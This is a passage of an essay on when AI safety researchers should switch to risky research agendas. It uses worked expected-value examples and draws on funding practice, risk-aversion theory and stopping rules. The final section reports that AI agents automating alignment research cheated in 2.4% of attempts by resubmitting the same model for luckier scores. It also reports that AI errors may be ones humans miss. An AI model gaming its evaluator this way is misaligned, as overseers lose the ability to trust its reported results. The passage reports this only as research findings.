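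Paying researchers when their projects fail also attracts people who won't try, which is one reason evaluators usually reward results. A funder could guard against this by asking for a detailed account of what the researcher attempted and why it didn't work. Someone who hadn't done the work would find it hard to write a convincing one. The account would also help the next person who tried the same idea.

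Joshua Engels's career after the sparse autoencoder results suggests that a published failure need not damage a track record. But a theorist who fails to find a definition may be unable to say whether a better one exists, which leaves little to publish. Some people will also prefer privacy. Of the 327 grants in the report by Bergal and colleagues, 52 went to people who asked the fund not to describe them publicly, possibly for good reasons unrelated to failure. The Transformative AI Fund plans to publish quarterly reports assessing its grants' impact, but it hasn't promised to describe individual failures. Those descriptions would be more useful to other researchers than an average.

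### When tolerance protects bad research

A funder that forgives every failure will eventually pay for careless work and for honest work on a wrong theory. People who have spent years on a theory are often the last to see that it is wrong. EA Funds expects most of its new grants to return little or nothing, so a run of disappointing grants would look much the same whether the fund had taken good risks or chosen badly.

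The Howard Hughes Medical Institute still ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28.3% of the remainder after the second, so only about 61% of scientists would get through both reviews. Their publications made a clear difference to their chances only at the second review. According to Azoulay and colleagues, reviewers at the first mainly wanted to see that a scientist had started new projects with uncertain outcomes. A scientist who had spent five years on safe work, or had done nothing, might therefore have disappointed them. The scientists also had to defend their work to eminent outsiders, who could tell a good idea that had failed from a bad one.

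AI safety would have trouble copying this part of the system. Even Azoulay and colleagues doubt that Howard Hughes could expand its reviews very far, because the reviews take up so much of the best scientists' time. Few people can judge a new theory of agency, and many of them know one another or work on competing theories. MIRI's undisclosed project was even harder to review, since an independent expert would have needed access to the work to criticise it. Its leaders deserve credit for stopping it themselves after about three years, but they also had the most reason to hope it would succeed.

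## When is it worth leaving successful work for a risky agenda?

A researcher considering a switch has to weigh how much good the new work might do against what would happen to their career if it failed. These two considerations can favor different choices. Suppose a researcher has five years to spend, and their current agenda will certainly do 1 unit of good, while a risky agenda has a 5% chance of doing 50 units and will otherwise do nothing. If they stay, their career value, meaning their income, standing and prospects afterwards, is 1.

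| | Chance | Good done | Career value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Switch and succeed | 5% | 50 | 1.5 |
| Switch and fail | 95% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Switch, on average | | 2.5 | about 0.46 |

On average, switching does two and a half times as much good but costs the researcher more than half of their career value.

If $p$ is the chance of success and $V$ is the payoff, switching does more good on average when

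$$pV > 1$$

With a 5% chance of success, the payoff has to be more than 20 times the value of staying, and at 1% it has to be more than 100 times. A researcher who cared only about their career would need a chance of success above about 55% for $0.4 + 1.1p$ to be greater than 1, and no risky agenda offers a chance that high.

Most people care about both the good they do and their careers. In the example, switching gains 1.5 units of good and loses about 0.55 units of career value, so it makes sense for anyone who thinks a unit of career value is worth less than about 2.75 units of good.

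All of these numbers are guesses, like Turner's 5% for shard theory. If the true chance is 2%, switching does no more good than staying, and hardly anyone can tell a 2% chance from a 5% one. The value of staying is also uncertain, because a researcher on a productive agenda can be fairly sure that they will publish something, but not that it will help. If there is only an even chance that the current agenda matters, staying is worth 0.5, and the break-even payoff at 5% falls from 20 to 10. These estimates are too uncertain to settle the decision, but the calculation shows how wrong a guess would have to be to change it.

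### Should people who want to do good ignore risk?

A risk-neutral person judges a gamble only by its average result. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Be more ambitious* that people should be fairly close to risk-neutral when trying to help others. A 10% chance of saving 200 lives saves 20 on average, while a 90% chance of saving 10 saves only 9, and each life saved matters as much as the one before. With money for themselves, by contrast, most people would rather have $10 million than a 20% chance of $100 million, because the first $10 million would change their lives far more than the next $90 million.

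80,000 Hours says that in fields such as research, a few very successful people often account for much of the total impact. It also thinks governments and charities avoid long shots, which leaves good ones for others to try.

People can also be averse to risk itself, even if extra money or success isn't worth less to them. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, says this pure risk aversion appears irrational under a variety of assumptions, but that some people defend it, including the philosopher Lara Buchak. In her theory, a person can reasonably give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. One simple version squares the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, so 5% counts as 0.25%. The risky agenda is then worth only 0.125 units, and its payoff would have to be 400 times the value of staying to break even. Few researchers would use this formula, but many probably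 feel that a 95% chance of achieving nothing is bad in itself.

### Twenty agendas at 5%

A long shot looks better to a whole field than to one person. If twenty people each try a different agenda with a 5% chance of success, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

On average, nineteen of the twenty people will still fail and have to look for other work.

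The chance that at least one of the twenty agendas succeeds is lower if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose all twenty assume that future AI will resemble today's language models, and there is a 50% chance that this is true. If it is true, each agenda has a 10% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each agenda still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 44%. If the assumption has only a 25% chance of being true, and each agenda then has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success falls to about 25%. A funder who wants to spread risk across twenty agendas therefore needs researchers who disagree with one another about fairly basic things.

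Extra successes may also be worth less than the first. If any one agenda would solve the problem, a second solution adds nothing. The first person to switch then adds 2.5 units on average, but the twentieth adds only about 0.94, because there is already a good chance that someone else will succeed. In this example, eighteen people should switch and the other two should stay, even if they care only about doing good.

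In *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, Christiano (2013) argues that altruists should usually accept more investment risk than other people, partly because risky investments have historically paid so well. But he thinks even a small donor, whose donations barely affect how much a cause has to spend, shouldn't ignore risk. Most donors' investments rise and fall together, so a donor who gets rich in a boom will find that other donors are richer too, and that someone has already funded the best projects. By the same reasoning, an unusual research agenda is worth more than an equally promising one that resembles what everyone else is trying.

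Brian Tomasik, who writes about effective altruism, thinks donors should be roughly risk-neutral about large charities that can easily use more money. He thinks they should be more risk-averse about small new charities, because returns diminish quickly and donors learn by supporting several. Most risky agendas in AI safety have only a few people working on them, so they are more like the small charities.

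### What the average leaves out

A researcher who fails may have less influence for years, and this effect is left out of the simplest argument for risk neutrality. Suppose career value also determines how much good a person does in each later five-year period. With three such periods to come, someone who stays does 4 units of good in total, and someone who switches does about 3.87 on average, so staying is slightly better even for a pure altruist. This assumes the damage is permanent. If the career recovered after five years, switching would again be clearly better.

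80,000 Hours accepts that people need to be able to try again, and tells readers to protect their health, finances and reputation before aiming high. It also says that someone who finds a long shot isn't working can probably move to something else without losing much. rmoehn's four years suggest this isn't true of everyone, though it may be true of someone with savings and a strong network.

Burnout can also stop people from trying again. *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a late 2022 essay by someone who was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment, urges people to make bigger bets and stop collecting credentials. The author thinks a community that keeps hinting to people that they aren't good enough, and can't become good enough, will burn them out. One reader had tried AI safety research, given up, and taken a relaxed, well-paid job in machine learning. They wished they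 had given up sooner, and complained that career advice in the field serves the cause as well as the person reading it. Another reader was told at a 2015 workshop that they probably weren't clever enough for alignment. They carried on, and two years later the person who had told them this admitted being wrong.

A third reader made a more useful distinction between people who are excited by the work and people who do it out of a vague sense of obligation. Those who are excited may well improve, and will at least enjoy trying. People working on a risky agenda get very little outside encouragement, so someone who switches only because of a calculation may not last long enough to have even the 5% chance.

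People also overestimate their chances of success. 80,000 Hours mentions a survey in which more than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to turn professional, although only about 2% do. In the worked example, overestimating the chance of success by a factor of two and a half eliminates the whole advantage of switching. Researchers are especially likely to have overestimated the chances of the agenda that looks best to them, because their errors are part of why it looks best. 80,000 Hours still thinks underconfidence is the more common mistake among people trying to do good, but this is an impression, and its readers may not be typical of people drawn to unusual theories.

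Finally, a failed agenda can do harm. A theory of how minds learn might help a company build more powerful AI before anyone can make it safe, and a convincing but mistaken safety method might persuade a company to release a dangerous system. If the risky agenda has a 5% chance of doing 30 units of harm, its average falls from 2.5 to 1, which is no better than staying. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding projects that might do serious harm. This advice is hard to follow in AI safety because researchers may not find out for years whether their work helped or hurt, and the safe agenda can do harm too.

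### The case for staying

Someone who is good at their present work gives up more by leaving it. Suppose a senior interpretability researcher could do 10 units of work a year on interpretability or 3 on a risky theory, and a young mathematician could do 4 or 2. If a unit of the theory is worth 2.5 units of interpretability, the senior researcher would give up 10 to gain 7.5, while the mathematician would give up 4 to gain 5. Although the senior researcher is better at both, the mathematician should switch and the senior researcher should stay, which is an example of what economists call comparative advantage.

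The pivot penalty suggests that such differences in skill are real. Skill also grows, so staying may become more valuable each year. A well-known researcher may do more for a risky agenda by staying, if they can persuade an employer to hire two people to work on it.

However, the person who should switch is often the one whose career would suffer most if the work failed. The mathematician has no reputation to fall back on if the theory fails, while the senior researcher could probably get another job. If nobody protects the mathematician from that risk, the field may have to rely on established people who are less suited to the work.

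In a 1986 talk, the mathematician Richard Hamming, who spent most of his career at Bell Labs, advised scientists to make a significant change of field about every seven years, because they use up their ideas. He had moved from numerical analysis to computer hardware and then to software. Changing fields makes a scientist a beginner again, and Hamming thought that was good for them. He had noticed that famous scientists often stop working on the small problems that great results usually grow out of.

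Hamming said that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable attack, however large the payoff. He said that he and his colleagues didn't work on time travel or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. His advice therefore supports a move by a researcher who is running out of ideas and has a promising one elsewhere, but not by one who only feels strongly that another problem matters more. He also had a secure job, and each of his moves was to a fairly close subject, much like those of the physicists whom Yang and colleagues call conservative adventurers.

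### Start with the part most likely to fail

An approach to a problem may fail, and a researcher can often find that out sooner than they expect. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post about alignment research, describes a hypothetical agenda that requires solving three problems, A, B and C. C looks nearly impossible, while A is pleasant to work on and gives constant signs of progress. If C has no solution, all the work on A is wasted. Starting with A makes sense if it helps with C, but not if it is a way to avoid C.

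One reader replied that when C is a frightening mess, people should first ask whether it can be solved at all, and whether A and B would provide most of the value without it. The author answered that in alignment they wouldn't, because an AI that is 90% understood could still kill everyone. The reader thought this was an open question, and expected most of the useful progress to come from people working on A and B. If the author is right, the 1 unit of good from staying on a tractable agenda may depend on somebody else solving C, but if the reader is right, it doesn't.

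Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, has worked out more exactly what to test first. The hardest step isn't always the right choice, because it may take years, and a quicker step might show just as clearly that the plan won't work. He recommends starting with the step that is likely to reveal failures fastest. If a step has a chance $p$ of success and takes time $t$, its failure rate is

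$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln p}{t}$$

Suppose an agenda in agent foundations needs a good definition (6 months' work, 30% chance of success), a proof (12 months, 60%) and a successful experiment (3 months, 80%). The failure rates are about 0.20 a month for the definition, 0.07 for the experiment and 0.04 for the proof, so the researcher should attempt them in that order. If they stop at the first failure, and each failure becomes clear only at the end of a step, the project will take 9.8 months on average. If they start with the step most likely to succeed and leave the definition until last, it will take 15.5 months on average. The chance of overall success is about 14% either way, but starting with the definition usually reveals a failure much sooner.

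An experiment may make no sense until the definition it relies on exists. Steinhardt therefore suggests looking for a low-effort way to learn whether each step is feasible before completing any of them. For example, a theorist could try the definition on three simple cases, or look for a counterexample to a theorem before trying to prove it.

He also warns against giving up on an approach because one attempt failed, since that attempt may cover only a tiny fraction of the ways to try it. He asks why the attempt failed and whether other versions would fail for the same reason. Feeling discouraged is a good reason to look for a proof that the approach can't work, but doesn't by itself show that it can't.

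### Switching a little at a time

A researcher can also give up less by trying the new agenda for a few months before leaving the old one. Suppose 1,000 researchers do this with agendas like the one in the example, of which 50 would eventually succeed and 950 would fail. If 80% of the agendas that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail produce encouraging results in the trial, then 230 researchers will see encouraging results, 40 of them from agendas that would succeed. A researcher who sees encouraging results therefore has about a 17% chance of success.

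If only those 230 people switch, the group averages 2.77 units of good and about 0.91 units of career value per person. Even if the trial itself reduces each average by 0.1 units, both are higher than if everyone had switched at once.

This depends on a trial that separates good ideas from bad ones. If the results were no better than a coin toss and half of the group switched, they would do only 1.75 units of good each. For the slowest agendas, a short trial might be worse than a coin toss, because it would favour ideas that produce something quickly. A person who spends one day a week on a very hard problem may also never get far enough to learn anything.

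Some evidence suggests that research groups gain from trying uncertain ideas alongside familiar ones. *Exploit or Explore?*, an economics paper on how scientific laboratories divide their resources, estimates from simulations that the laboratories would have produced substantially less work and received fewer citations if they hadn't explored. But a laboratory can explore with one project while others keep it going, whereas an individual has to find time to do both.

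A partial switch can also mean taking on legible work to support illegible work, which Benson-Tilsen recommends as a way to limit sacrifices. But the legible work may bring praise and deadlines, and gradually take over.

People who switch completely can decide beforehand when they will stop. A useful stopping rule includes a date and what the researcher expects to know by then. Someone might write, "If I can't state a definition that handles these three cases by next June, and two people who understand the subject can't see how to repair it, I will stop." A rule requiring two published papers by June would encourage low-risk work instead. Involving other people helps because they have less reason to cling to the idea.

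Suppose that such a rule raises career value after a failure from 0.4 to 0.7, because the researcher leaves sooner, but lowers the chance of success from 5% to 4.5%, because it sometimes ends an agenda that would have worked. The researcher's average career value then rises from 0.46 to 0.74, while the average good falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Many people would accept that trade. Exit grants would make the rule easier to follow.

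Researchers who set a rule for when to stop know least about the problem on the first day, so forbidding any change to the rule would be foolish. The Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, and a rule that demanded success after one year would have stopped many of them. But researchers could agree to explain to someone else, before changing the rule, what they have learned that justifies the change.

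Leaving is less frightening for a researcher who has a way back. 80,000 Hours points out that when Bill Gates left Harvard to start Microsoft, he made sure he could return if the company failed. A researcher might ask for unpaid leave instead of resigning, or keep up one collaboration on the old topic. An employer may refuse the leave, and a collaboration takes time. But having a way back can change the decision more than spending another month wondering whether the chance of success is 3% or 6%.

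### If there is little time left

People who expect very powerful AI within a few years have less time for a slow agenda to produce useful results. Suppose nobody could use the risky agenda's results for ten years, and there is only a 40% chance that powerful AI will take longer than that. The 5% chance of useful success then falls to 2%, and switching is no better than staying. Turner moved from shard theory to experiments partly for this reason.

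The same belief makes future career value less important. In the earlier example, the researcher's influence in the three later five-year periods was enough to make staying the better choice. A researcher who expects no more than five years of useful work can give that later influence little weight. Short timelines therefore weaken one of the main altruistic reasons for caution. They also favour work that can finish soon, so a risky agenda that would succeed or fail within two years might look better than it would under longer timelines.

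Benson-Tilsen thinks a short deadline makes the search for new ideas more urgent, while people who prefer tractable work answer that new ideas won't help if they arrive too late.

Work that made sense when people expected to have more time can also look strange later. In the discussion of *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, one reader joked that Yudkowsky had put off the hard problems to write Harry Potter fan fiction. The author replied that Yudkowsky had hoped his writing would produce a dozen better versions of himself, and hadn't known then that the critical period might come in the 2020s.

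Forecasts like these are very uncertain, and underestimating the time left does a person more harm than overestimating it. Someone who leaves university or spends their savings because they expect only five years, and turns out to have forty, will live with the consequences for most of their life. A field can protect itself by having some people prepare for each possibility, but one person can't easily do the same with a career.

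### When AI can do the measurable research

AI systems have begun to do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five AI agents ten problems to work on, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small model, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could see what the others had found, and they repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

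For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each person.

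The comparison put the people at a disadvantage, because they couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For that reason, Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct comparison. But being able to make so many attempts is itself an advantage, since no human researcher could try 150 methods in two days. The agents did just as well when they weren't given a human idea to start from.

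AI automation lowers the value of staying on an agenda whose results are easy to measure. If AI would soon do 60% of what a researcher would have done, staying adds only 0.4 units of good instead of 1, and a risky agenda with a 5% chance of success needs a payoff of 8 units to break even, down from 20. Staying may also become less safe for a career, because employers will pay less for small benchmark improvements when they can buy them from AI for $4 an hour.

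Chen and colleagues chose these problems because public tests for them already existed. They contrast them with harder problems, such as eliciting latent knowledge, where nobody can reliably tell whether a solution works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AISI, 2026) argues that much of alignment research is of this harder kind. Researchers can't release a dangerous AI to see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results mean. People often get such judgments wrong. Science usually corrects these errors by trying again, but after a serious mistake with a powerful AI, researchers might not get to try again.

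Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make errors that are harder to catch than human ones, even if the AIs aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards them for work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will be the ones people miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Ten papers that each seem to show a new AI is safe provide much less evidence if they all rely on the same false assumption. Similarly, twenty agendas that share an assumption offer less than a 64% chance of success.

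On this view, people should move towards problems that AI can't yet solve reliably, including how to check AI's work. Bowkis and colleagues list deciding which research directions deserve support as another task that is hard to supervise, so a researcher who asks an AI whether to switch should treat the answer with some caution.

One argument for waiting is that if AI will be able to do ten years of agent foundations research in a month, a person who spends five years on it now may achieve very little that matters. The argument depends on whether anyone could recognise a correct theory when the AI produced it. That would take people who already know the subject well, because they couldn't learn it in that month. AI may still help them a great deal with the parts that are easy to check, such as proofs.

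We can't safely assume that people will have more original ideas than AI agents. The agents tended to copy the dominant literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. But when an AI judge scored ideas for novelty, the agents' winning methods got 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power-seeking, while the human ideas got 36 and 41. When Chen and colleagues made the agents reject anything too familiar, the scores rose to 64 and 66. In broader tests, the more novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. An AI judge may be a poor guide to originality, and eight hours is not long to come up with a new idea, but these results don't suggest that human researchers are naturally more adventurous.

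Some of the most useful moves may be to problems close to a researcher's current work. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests while AI agents search for methods that pass them, and they warn that the agents can do nothing about a failure for which no test exists. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. An evaluations researcher could start designing tests for failures that nobody can yet measure, or ways to catch an AI that cheats more skilfully. Success would be much less certain, but the researcher could still use most of what they know.
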